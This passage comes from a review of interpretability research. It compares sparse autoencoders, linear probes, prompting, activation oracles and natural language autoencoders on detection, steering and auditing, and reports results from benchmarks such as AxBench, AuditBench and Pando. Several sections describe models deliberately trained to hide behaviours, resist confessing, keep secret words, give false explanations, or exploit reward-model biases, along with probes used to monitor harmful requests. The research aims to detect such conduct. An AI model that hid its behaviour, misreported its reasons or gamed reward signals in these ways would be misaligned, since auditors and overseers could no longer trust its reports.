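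SAEs trained on the same data can also learn substantially different features. Ghosh and colleagues cite a study by Paulo and Belrose in which this happened when the SAEs differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights. Two other studies they cite make the differences look less serious. In one, the features of different SAEs covered similar regions of activation space as a group. In the other, the features that changed with the seed contributed little to reconstruction and fell within a few regions that stayed the same from run to run. Different SAEs may therefore identify the same important parts of the space but divide them into different directions.

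That is less of a problem for someone using latents to find ideas to test than for someone who wants a list of the network's concepts. More data may not be enough to produce a definitive list. Ghosh and colleagues prove that as the data grow, an SAE trained on a random part of the data will approach the same features as one trained on all of it, but only if training finds the best solution and every best solution contains the same features. The second condition can fail with the standard penalty, as in Potts's example of a concept split between two identical latents.

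## Sparse autoencoders against linear probes and prompting

Interpretability scores and reconstruction errors matter mainly to people who study networks. A tougher test for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is how well they perform on tasks that others care about too, such as detecting harmful requests or making a model write about a chosen subject. Simple methods already exist for both, since a linear probe can detect a property of a text and a prompt can set the subject. Researchers published the main comparisons in early 2025, within months of Gemma Scope's release.

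### Adding SAE probes to a toolkit

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 datasets of texts with yes-or-no labels. The tasks included spotting front-page headlines, picking out basketball players from a list of athletes' names, and judging whether a sentence was grammatical. They ran each text through Gemma 2 9B, recorded the activation at the last token, and trained classifiers to predict the label from it.

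For the SAE probes, they chose Gemma Scope latents in the same way as SAEBench's sparse probing test and fitted a logistic regression to the best 16 or 128. They hoped that using a small set of meaningful latents would make overfitting less likely. The five baselines, which used the original activations, were logistic regression (an ordinary linear probe), regression on PCA components, nearest neighbours, boosted trees and a small neural network. They chose each method's settings from ten options. The score was AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

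Anyone who tries many SAE probes on the test data will probably find one that beats the baselines by luck. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues imitated a practitioner who has to choose a method before seeing the test data. For each dataset, they took the method with the highest AUC on separate validation data and recorded its AUC on the test data. They did this once with only the baselines available and once with the SAE probes added:

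gain = test AUC of the method chosen from baselines and SAE probes − test AUC of the method chosen from baselines only

The gain from adding SAE probes can be negative. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.91 on the validation data and 0.90 on the test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.92 and 0.88. A practitioner with both would choose the SAE probe for its higher validation score and score 0.02 lower on the test data than with logistic regression.

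With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced labels, this procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers had expected little benefit with so much data, so they made the tasks harder by cutting the training data to as few as two examples and making one label as rare as 5 percent. The procedure then chose SAE probes on up to 40 datasets, but average performance still didn't improve meaningfully.

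They also flipped up to half of the training labels and, on eight tasks, altered the test texts. They compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression because validation data are unreliable in these conditions. Logistic regression did better on average in both conditions.

One failure was easy to trace. A latent described as "mentions of living rooms" detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English sentences, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated them into French. The latent did not respond to the French phrase at all, which its description did not indicate.

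### A gain that shrank

Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that SAE probes did slightly better than ordinary probes at detecting misuse of biology. The SAE probes used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text instead of its value at the last token. The baseline probes used the highest value of each raw coordinate of the residual stream, which put them at a disadvantage. A latent's highest value shows whether its concept appears in the text, but a single coordinate has no special meaning, so its highest value is much less informative.

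Kantamneni and colleagues tried pooling on 60 of their datasets. SAE probes that read only the last token had beaten the baselines 2.2 percent of the time. With pooling, their win rate rose to 19.6 percent, but the baselines were still reading only the last token. The researchers then added a baseline that could use the whole text:

score = Σ wₜ (xₜ · v), with weights wₜ proportional to exp(xₜ · q)

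Here xₜ is the activation at token t. Training adjusts q to pick out the relevant tokens and v to detect the property in them. Once the baselines included this probe, the SAEs' win rate fell to 8.7 percent. Nearly two thirds of the earlier increase had come from using the whole text only for the SAE probes.

Something similar happened when the researchers used SAEs to look for faults in the datasets. In one set of texts written by humans and AI, a latent for punctuation separated the two groups well because the AI texts tended to end with a period and the human ones with a space. But the researchers' logistic regression probe also responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it on 2.8 million tokens of other text, so it could have revealed the same fault.

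In CoLA, a well-known grammar dataset, an SAE latent for ungrammatical text disagreed with many incorrect labels. Logistic regression also found such errors, but the single latent was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences. In both cases, the researchers also found the problem with an SAE first and only then looked for a baseline that could find it.

The choice of layer may have put the SAEs at a disadvantage. Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 for the main experiments because the baselines did best there. A network might represent a concept with one clear direction in some layers and only through many weak signals in others. An ordinary probe can add up the weak signals, but a probe limited to 16 latents mostly can't, so a badly chosen layer lowers its accuracy more. The researchers did not select the best layer for each method separately, so we don't know how much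 the choice of layer affected the results.

### DeepMind's test on harmful requests

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had built Gemma Scope, tested SAEs on one task with obvious practical value, detecting harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B whether or not the model complies. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues described probes for this task in a March 2025 post.

The probes' training set had 4,046 examples, and the validation set had another 1,014. Some harmful requests came with a jailbreak. Other examples put harmful text inside an innocent task, such as counting its words, and were labeled "harmless". The final test had 3,850 examples from different sources, with new jailbreaks and new innocent tasks, so a probe could not succeed just by recognizing familiar wording.

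An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 on the final test. The best single latent could not fit the training data. A probe with about 20 latents fit the training data and did well on similar examples, but it did distinctly worse on the final test. The team had expected a few meaningful latents to work better on unfamiliar requests.

Gemma Scope's SAEs had not been trained on the model's own replies in conversations, so the team trained them further on chat data, which closed only about half of the gap. They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation, with no limit on the number of latents. This probe scored 0.002 below a probe on the original activations for familiar kinds of request, but 0.048 below it on the final test. The SAE had therefore lost information that mattered mostly for unfamiliar requests.

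SAEs did help the team clean its data. In an early version, only the harmless requests contained questions. The team noticed this because an SAE latent for question marks separated the two groups so well. They removed this and other giveaways before training the final probes. That helped the linear probe as well, so its score is partly due to the SAEs.

### Linear probes as monitors

Smith and colleagues were surprised by how well the linear probe worked, and expected that developers could already use such probes to monitor for unsafe behaviour with little extra compute. An activation in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers, so a probe needs about 7,000 arithmetic operations per token, while the model itself needs roughly 18 billion.

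Reading a single SAE latent takes about as much compute as running a probe, but training an SAE requires billions of tokens, while the probe needed only about 4,000 labelled examples. The team also still had to use labels to find the right SAE latents.

A probe with a near-perfect AUC can still raise too many false alarms to work alone. Suppose 100 requests in a million are harmful, and a probe catches them all but also flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. It will raise about 1,000 false alarms and 100 correct ones. A probe like this would be most useful for selecting requests for a more resource-intensive check.

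### DeepMind's decision and the objections

The team announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority for the time being and planned to work on other topics, such as comparing models and studying models built to behave deceptively. Smith and colleagues wrote that their own result would not have been enough to change course. They were also influenced by Kantamneni and colleagues' results and by negative results on steering and on removing dangerous knowledge from models. They found few cases in which SAEs had beaten good baselines, and most of those involved rather artificial tasks. They still recommended SAEs for exploring unexplained behaviour, but suspected that the field had over-invested in them.

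Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both the DeepMind study and Kantamneni and colleagues' study, so the two studies are not independent. But both researchers had helped build Gemma Scope, so they had little reason to want SAEs to fail.

Some readers of the post objected that a test with known labels is the wrong test for a discovery tool. A linear probe learns whichever direction best fits the labels, while an SAE is trained without them. The model's representation of harm may mostly, but not exactly, match the labellers' definition. An SAE that found that representation exactly would still score lower than the probe on the labels. One reader suggested predicting something the model does, such as whether it will refuse, instead of a human-assigned label.

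This objection is a good reason not to conclude that the latents misrepresent the model. Smith and colleagues had themselves become unsure whether even a perfect SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. But for someone who needs to detect harmful requests, the probe still works better.

Sam Marks, a researcher who joined the discussion, described a situation in which labels are not enough. If profession goes together with gender in every available biography, a probe trained to recognize profession may rely on gender instead, and no example in the data would reveal the mistake. With an SAE, a person can read the descriptions of the latents and remove the ones about gender. Marks and colleagues had done this successfully, but Marks acknowledged that a simple method based on deleting words also worked well on the same task. Another participant doubted that the problem would often arise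 if people put serious effort into collecting better data.

### Steering in AxBench

Golden Gate Claude had made steering a famous use of SAEs. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other ways of getting a model to bring a chosen concept into its answers. Potts, the early critic of SAEs, was one of the researchers.

They tested two layers in each of the instruction-following versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from the published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so every concept came with a latent that was supposed to represent it. GPT-4o-mini wrote texts containing each concept, and the methods that needed training got 144 examples per concept, half with the concept and half without.

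One of the simplest methods is difference-in-means, which computes

w = average activation with the concept − average activation without it

and steers by replacing each activation x with x + αw, where α sets the strength. SAE steering adds the latent's direction instead. LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, trains a small number of extra weights. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, which the researchers placed before the user's request.

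A language model then rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for its use of the concept (c), its relevance to the request (r) and its fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but any rating of 0 makes the score 0, so a model that only repeats the word "bridge" scores 0. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths, chose the one that scored best on five requests, and tested it on five others.

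They also tested how well the methods could detect the concepts in text. The table gives averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
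| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

Prompting steered best by a wide margin, and even difference-in-means beat the SAEs. ReFT-r1, a new method from Wu and colleagues, trains one direction to both detect and produce a concept. It came closest to prompting among the methods that add a direction to the activations.

In detection, choosing the latent with labelled examples closed about 90 percent of the gap between the SAEs and difference-in-means. The SAEs usually contained a suitable latent, but the published descriptions often pointed to a different one. Wu and colleagues accept that poor descriptions explain some of the SAEs' weakness. The detection test may also have been too easy, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

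Better detection did not bring better steering, however. Choosing latents with labels slightly lowered the SAEs' steering score, and the linear probe was excellent at detection but steered worse than the SAEs. To see how this can happen, suppose one coordinate of an activation holds the concept plus some noise, and another holds only the same noise. The best detector subtracts the second coordinate from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). But the concept changes only the first coordinate, so the right direction for steering is (1, 0). Adding the detector's direction would also push the second coordinate to an unnatural value. Difference-in-means finds (1, 0) because the noise averages out.

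### Choosing latents that affect the output

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argued that AxBench had steered with the wrong latents. Some latents mainly respond to words in the input, others mainly affect which words the model produces, and few do both. Strongly increasing a latent that responded to "primary" made the model write "school" over and over, as if it had just read "primary". Increasing a latent that promoted the word "hair" produced a fairly natural sentence about a girl with messy hair.

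To find latents of the second sort, they first calculated which 20 tokens each latent's direction should make more likely. They then increased the latent while the model read a neutral phrase, "In my experience," and took the one of these tokens that the model now ranked highest. From its probability p and its rank r among the V tokens in the vocabulary, they computed

P = (1 − r/V) × p

The latent's output score is the increase in P compared with the unsteered model. It needs no labelled data.

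They then repeated AxBench's steering test on Gemma 2 9B, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1.

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAEs, reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAEs, Arad and colleagues, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAEs, Arad and colleagues, selected latents | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, reported by Wu and colleagues | 1.075 | 1.072 |

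Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement from better selection, but they are comparing the last SAE row with the first. In their own setup, selection raised the score by 86 percent in layer 20 and by 21 percent in layer 31. In layer 31, three quarters of the total increase came before they removed any latents. By then they had changed the requests, the judge model and, somewhat, the way of setting the steering strength. LoRA and prompting might also have scored higher under these conditions, but the study reuses the old scores for both.

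Selection also changes the task, because when Arad and colleagues drop a latent, they drop its concept from the average too, while the scores for LoRA and prompting still cover all the concepts. In a separate test on latents from every layer, even a much lower threshold of 0.01 removed about 60 percent of them. The selected score is useful to someone who can choose among concepts that steer well, but a user who wants one particular concept may find that its latent was removed.

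### Labelling latents with supervised data

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic descriptions with human labels. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active and found the tag that this share predicted best. They excluded latents whose output score was too low and tags with too few posts, then took the 50 best pairs from each site.

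When the steering strength was chosen separately for each pair, the selected latents steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench on several of the sites, but prompting still did better.

Their control experiments show that the choice of latents explains part of the gain. When they steered with 100 random latents and the usual automatic descriptions, the scores were about as low as in AxBench, so the new test conditions did not cause the gain. Steering improved when they kept the automatic descriptions but used the latents their procedure had selected. It improved even without the output score, which added only a modest amount.

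The choice of concepts probably explains some of the rest. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels than with the automatic descriptions, perhaps because simple labels are easier for a model to follow. But LoRA's score still came from AxBench's original concepts, and it might also have risen if Jørgensen and Hansen had run LoRA on the new labels. The claim that SAEs match LoRA is therefore less well supported than the claim that they trail prompting.

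Using a separate strength for each latent is unlikely to explain the gain. Jørgensen and Hansen write that AxBench used one strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues state that they chose the strength in AxBench independently for every concept.

The selected latents came close to prompting on the rating for the concept alone, so most of the remaining gap must come from relevance and fluency. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe steering with latents as "controlled damage" to the model and consider it less useful in production than in research, where it can confirm that a latent's label is right.

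Other work from 2026 also combines SAEs with labelled data. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that choosing the latents with the highest statistical scores is not the best strategy, and that latents similar to a linear probe's direction often steer about as well. Methods like these can improve steering, but they give up one of the main attractions of SAEs, the ability to work without labels.

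The best recent result for SAE steering comes from a narrow task. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Morise (2026) steered models to ask one of seven types of question about a topic, such as questions about causes or alternatives. Each steering vector combined many latents, chosen to move the model's pattern of active latents towards the pattern in thousands of example questions. On Gemma 2 9B, steering produced the intended type of question more often than a prompt did for five of the seven types. But for each type, Morise reports the best result from 17 steering strengths and two limits on how far the vector could push the model from ordinary questions, so some of the lead may come from having many settings to choose from.

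SAEs became a standard tool for detecting and steering known concepts before anyone had shown that they outperformed probes or prompts. The first large comparisons found that they did worse. Better feature selection has since narrowed the gap in steering, but for most concepts a prompt is still easier and more effective.

### Finding concepts that nobody has named

Peng and colleagues argue that their distinction between known and unknown concepts explains the results. SAEs have lost at detection and steering, where the user already knows the concept. A researcher who wants to know what makes people click on a headline doesn't yet have a concept to describe in a prompt or label for a probe.

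Movva, one of the two lead authors of that paper, had already developed a way to use SAEs for such questions. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) sets out its three steps. An SAE first turns the embedding of each text, a vector that represents the whole text, into a list of latent strengths z. A statistical model then selects the latents that best predict the outcome y, such as the number of clicks. One option is LASSO, a regression that minimizes

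Σ (y − β · z)² + λ‖β‖₁

Like the penalty in a standard SAE, the penalty on the weights β makes most of them exactly zero, so only a few latents remain. In the last step, a language model compares texts that strongly activate each remaining latent with texts that don't activate it, and describes the difference. The description becomes a hypothesis, for example that headlines about protests get more clicks.

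A faulty latent does less harm in generating hypotheses than in detection or steering. Suppose a latent for protests misses half of the headlines about them. Using it as a detector would miss those headlines too, but a researcher could still get a hypothesis about protests from it. The researcher could then test the hypothesis without the latent, by having people or a language model mark every headline that mentions a protest.

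Peng and colleagues report that, on datasets such as news headlines and speeches in Congress, this method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, topic models (which group words that tend to occur together) or counts of short phrases. People also rated its hypotheses as more helpful. The method did better than the same procedure without the SAE, in which the statistical model selected coordinates of the embedding directly. The SAE therefore contributed something beyond the selection and description steps.

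Much of the evidence comes from the method's developers, and the prompting baseline is likely to improve as language models do. Peng and colleagues do not mention PCA or ICA among the baselines, although ICA has since matched public SAEs when a classifier can use only a few components. Their method also relies on a few components that a language model can describe, so ICA would be a natural next comparison.

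Other researchers have begun to use the approach. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) builds on it for social science, using SAEs pretrained on other text. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation* adapts the selection step so that researchers can account for variables they already know about. Peng and colleagues also describe a study of the human ratings used to train chatbots, in which researchers used SAEs to find that raters often preferred toxic answers and tended to reject answers that emphasized environmental sustainability.

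Peng and colleagues' other main example is Anthropic's work on how a language model plans a rhyme. After a line ending in "grab it", latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active before the model began the next line, which ended in "rabbit". The researchers did not have to guess beforehand that the model would plan ahead. Experiments that changed these activations supported the planning explanation, but they did not test whether a simpler tool would have led to the same discovery.

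## Activation explainers and auditing tools against questioning the model

An SAE latent comes with a direction and a list of texts that activate it, but someone still has to work out what it means. Activation explainers skip that step by describing another model's activations in words. Two simple baselines for them are to have an ordinary language model read the same text as the model under study, and to have an auditor ask the model under study what it is doing.

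### How activation oracles work

The first explainers, Patchscopes and SelfIE, both from 2024, needed no training. They copy an activation from one run of a model into a second run, whose prompt asks for a description. LatentQA, from December of that year, fine-tunes the model used in the second run to answer questions about the activations.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on a wider mix of tasks. (Karvonen had earlier led the work on SAEBench.) An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the researchers add an activation v from the studied model to the oracle's own activation h in an early layer:

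h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

This gives v the same length as h, so large and small activations have a similar effect. Fine-tuning then minimizes

−log q(answer | question, activations)

where q is the probability that the oracle gives to the correct answer. Some training questions ask about instructions in the studied model's prompt, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate. Others are yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets. In a third task, which needs no labels, the oracle predicts the words just before or after the tokens that the activations came from. The whole set has about a million examples, and training took 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters.

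### How natural language autoencoders work

Apart from that third task, an oracle learns only from questions whose answers the researchers already know. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed this requirement. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a text z, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation r(z). Training minimizes

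‖h − r(z)‖², averaged over many activations and texts

This is the reconstruction error of an SAE, but with text in the middle instead of a list of latent strengths. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. Gradients can't pass through a choice of words, so reinforcement learning trains the verbalizer to produce texts with a lower reconstruction error.

This loss does not require the text to be readable or true. In some early runs, the verbalizer's output became garbled even as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on summaries written by Claude, which brought explained variance to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The explanations stayed readable, but they still made many false claims about the input, such as quoting phrases that it did not contain. The rate of false claims hardly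 changed during training, although reconstruction improved.

NLAs also need much more compute than oracles. The reinforcement learning for a 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 GPUs, and the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation it explains.

### Reading the prompt as a baseline

Suppose the studied model reads a sentence about the United States, and an explainer that sees only the activations names the currency as the dollar. The studied model may itself have retrieved the currency, or the explainer may have recovered the words "United States" from the activations and supplied the currency from its own knowledge. Researchers call the second case text inversion. They learn nothing from it about the studied model except its input, which they already had.

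In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026; first released September 2025) tested whether explainers convey privileged information, which they define as information available from a model's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs. They took six sets of facts, such as countries and their currencies, that earlier researchers had used to test explainers, and gave an ordinary copy of the model only the text and the question.

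On Llama 3.1 8B, this baseline and LatentQA both had an average accuracy of 0.64, while Patchscopes had 0.38. On Ministral 8B, the baseline had 0.68, LatentQA 0.61 and Patchscopes 0.27. The scoring probably lowered the baseline's accuracy, because an answer had to appear within the first 20 tokens and ordinary models tend to be wordy.

Li and colleagues then checked whether text inversion was possible by training a separate model to rebuild the input from one layer's activations. They gave the rebuilt text to an ordinary Llama model, whose accuracy averaged 0.64 across the six sets, compared with 0.61 for LatentQA on the same layer. These tests therefore can't show whether LatentQA itself works by rebuilding the text.

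For a better test, Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about invented people, which the explainer had never seen. LatentQA named the right country 72 percent of the time when a reader could guess the facts from the people's names, but 3 percent of the time after the researchers shuffled the facts. Neither LatentQA nor Patchscopes ever gave a correct answer when the countries, foods and other answers were also invented.

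In a follow-up with more people and fewer possible answers, they also taught the facts to the explainer. LatentQA's accuracy then averaged 24 percent, but it averaged 27 percent when the studied model had never learned the facts, so the correct answers can't have come from that model's knowledge. Some were probably lucky guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers.

### Secrets that are not in the text

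Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles mainly on information missing from the text, using models that other researchers had fine-tuned to keep a secret. Some of these models played a version of the game Taboo, giving hints about a word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier white-box method (one that uses the model's internals). Text inversion can't explain this result because the word appears nowhere in the text.

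They also compared the oracle with black-box methods, which use only inputs and outputs. The best one had the model continue a user's message that began with words like "The secret is". The oracle matched or beat it on two of the three kinds of secret. On a fourth task, identifying the harmful advice a model had been fine-tuned on, the oracle tied with a specialized white-box method, and the black-box methods did slightly worse.

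The results on invented people were weaker. With shuffled facts, the oracles for three open models answered about 14 percent of questions correctly, up from 5 percent without oracle training, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 percent. These results are evidence of some privileged information, but the fine-tuned open models answered over 80 percent of open-ended questions correctly when the researchers asked them directly. An oracle is therefore worth using only when a model can't or won't answer for itself. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their tests favour such cases. Simple prompting also worked well when they tried to detect a model's false statements.

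### AObench

By March 2026, three other researchers had complained in a post that existing oracles were hard to use because their answers were often vague or invented. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) turned these complaints into a set of tests called AObench, which they released that June.

They blamed part of the problem on the LatentQA training data, which rewards guessing because many of its questions ask for prompt details that the activations may not contain. They built a replacement from the step-by-step reasoning that the studied model writes before it answers. A language model split each piece of reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second half. It chose questions that would be hard to answer from the text of the first half but might be answerable from the activations.

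Changing only this dataset raised the oracle's overall score from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. The score rose to 0.435 with the use of several layers, text written by the studied model and a stronger injection of the activations. The answers also became less vague, but they still frequently contain made-up details, and Bauer and colleagues describe the capability gains as marginal.

Some of the earlier poor results came from how people had tested the oracles. On one yes-or-no task, an oracle nearly always answered "no", so its accuracy was 50 percent. Its relative confidence in "yes" still separated the "yes" cases from the "no" cases well, with an AUC of 0.83. Another task asked why a model was about to change its mind mid-reasoning. The original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when it saw only the last activation and 2.10 when it saw the last 50. The second score was low, but higher than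 the ordinary model's score when it read the full text.

Other comparisons favoured simple methods. Even after further training on a group of narrow tasks, the oracle consistently failed to beat linear probes on them. Bauer and colleagues write that in many cases a person can reach the same insight by reading the model's written reasoning.

An easy way to catch invented answers is to ask several times and check whether the answers agree. On Taboo words, a single answer was right 46.6 percent of the time. When at least eight of ten answers agreed, the agreed answer was right 94.3 percent of the time, but only 19.4 percent of cases reached that level of agreement.

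### Rebuilding the text openly

In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) use text inversion as the method itself. They train one model to rebuild the source text from the activation of its last token. A second model then answers questions from the rebuilt text alone. A user can read that text and see where a wrong answer came from.

On activations from Llama 3.1 8B, this procedure scored 0.61 on questions about short texts, compared with 0.48 for LatentQA and 0.42 for an activation oracle. The comparison gave the procedure an advantage, because the model that graded the answers had also provided the reward for training it, while LatentQA and the oracle had no such training. Before that training, the procedure scored 0.46, slightly below LatentQA. Its rebuilt texts also became repetitive, and in more than a quarter of them, repeated phrases made up at least half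 of the text.

The questions were about the source text, so this result mainly concerns how much of the input an explainer can recover. It still counts against activation oracles, because explicitly reconstructing the text works at least as well as questioning an oracle for learning what the text was about, and the original text is usually available anyway.

### Blind spots

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* that training an oracle on the model an auditor suspects can make the oracle worse at revealing what that model hides. They fine-tuned models to each hide one of five words in a Taboo game and trained a separate oracle on each model. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the hidden word 94 percent of the time. Oracles trained on models hiding a different word did so 71 percent of the time, and oracles trained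 on models hiding the same word only 35 percent.

Linear probes could still detect the word inside the oracle that failed to name it. With models trained to refuse all questions about the word, every oracle did worse and the differences were smaller. An oracle's failure to name a concept is therefore weak evidence that the concept is absent. Karvonen and colleagues avoided this particular risk by training their oracles only on the original models.

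### AuditBench

The most important proposed use for these tools is auditing, which means searching a model for hidden or unwanted behaviour before people rely on it. The obvious baseline is to question the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, February 2026) is a large comparison.

The researchers gave each version of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. Half of the models learned the behaviour from sample conversations and half from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, using a milder method for half and a stronger one for the rest. This produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

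A Claude model acted as the investigator. It could always chat with the model under test, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if one of them described the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

Three of the tools change how the investigator questions the model. Prefilling forces an answer to begin with chosen words, user sampling makes the model write the user's next message, and text completion makes it continue a plain document. In the scaffolded versions, another language model writes a varied set of prompts for the tool, runs them all and returns the results.

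| Available to the investigator | Success rate (percent) |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0 |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2 |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6 |
| Chat only | 35.5 |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5 to 35.0 |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3 |

Scaffolding made the difference because the investigator used the plain tools badly. In two thirds of the runs where text completion was available, the investigator never tried it.

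The five white-box tools were activation oracles, SAEs, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which converts an activation in the middle of the network directly into word predictions. On models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 percent with chat alone to 46.9 percent. Oracles and one kind of steering helped most. On models that had learned from conversations and had the same milder training, the average stayed within a point of the chat-only rate. After the stronger training, the tools lowered the investigator's average success rate by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 points on conversation-trained ones.

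Internal access helped the investigator in one case. Some models argued against regulating AI, but only when discussing particular laws. In the document-trained version with milder training, the investigator found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chatting alone. With an SAE, the investigator noticed latents for AI governance, asked about policy and found the behaviour in 8 runs. The investigator found it in 14 runs with an activation oracle and in 15 with scaffolded prefilling.

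The comparison between scaffolded and white-box tools was not quite even. The scaffolded tools used many varied prompts, and the investigator could give hints about what to try. The oracle, the SAE and the logit lens read activations from 50 generic prompts. White-box tools might do better with equally well-chosen prompts, though Sheshadri and colleagues put considerable work into filtering the tools' output.

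Text completion's lead also depends on how the models were trained. It succeeded more than 80 percent of the time on models trained on documents, possibly because it prompted them to reproduce parts of those documents. On models that were trained on conversations and received the stronger training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. These models may be the most realistic targets, but nobody knows which kind of training best imitates a model that hides something of its own accord.

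### Natural language autoencoders in audits

In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. The model had been trained on invented documents about the biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and had learned to exploit these biases. To win, an automated auditor had to find out that the model knew about the biases, not just list its odd habits. The auditor won 12 to 15 percent of the time with NLAs and less than 3 percent without them, even when it had other interpretability tools. When the auditor could search the text containing the invented documents, search alone worked well and NLAs added nothing.

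The verbalizer started as a copy of the altered Haiku model, so its weights already contained what that model had learned from the documents. When it mentioned reward models, the information may have come from those weights instead of the activation. The activations probably mattered somewhat, because NLAs for a later layer did not mention reward models. Either source would show an auditor something the altered model had learned, but if the weights are enough, there may be easier ways to get the information out. Scaffolded text completion would be a natural baseline, since it did best in AuditBench on models that had learned from documents.

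Researchers have also used NLAs to come up with hypotheses. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA explanations mentioned the other language long before the answer began. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. As with hypotheses from SAEs, the evidence came from a separate check.

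Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), an outside team, have since tested NLAs more strictly in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of a Taboo model and gave the verbalizer the difference. The verbalizer named the secret word for most of the Taboo models. The most informative activations came from tokens before the user's prompt. That text is the same whatever the user asks, so the verbalizer could not have inferred the word from it. On a separate test of identifying harmful fine-tuning, NLAs outperformed a black-box baseline but not the best existing methods for comparing models.

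### When the model's own explanation is false

A model under audit may explain itself truthfully, give no explanation or mislead the auditor. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, built a benchmark that separates these cases. They point out that a white-box tool can seem useful only because nobody asked the model the right question.

The study used 720 small models, all versions of Gemma 2 2B, each trained to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule. Each input had ten fields, such as a car's colour and horsepower, and the rule was a decision tree that used between one and four of them. A third of the models learned to give the true reason after their answer, a third to give a false reason based on other fields, and a third only to answer.

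A language model then saw ten inputs with the model's answers, worked out a rule and used it to predict the answers to new inputs. In most conditions it also received one further source of information about the same ten inputs. Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much a white-box tool can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Here I measures how much information the tool's output W adds about the answer Y for someone who already has the ten examples D, the model's explanation V and the new input X. If the explanation already reveals the rule, I is zero and no tool can improve the best possible prediction.

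The table shows the percentage of new answers predicted correctly. The uncertainty is about two points either way.

| Added to the ten examples | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
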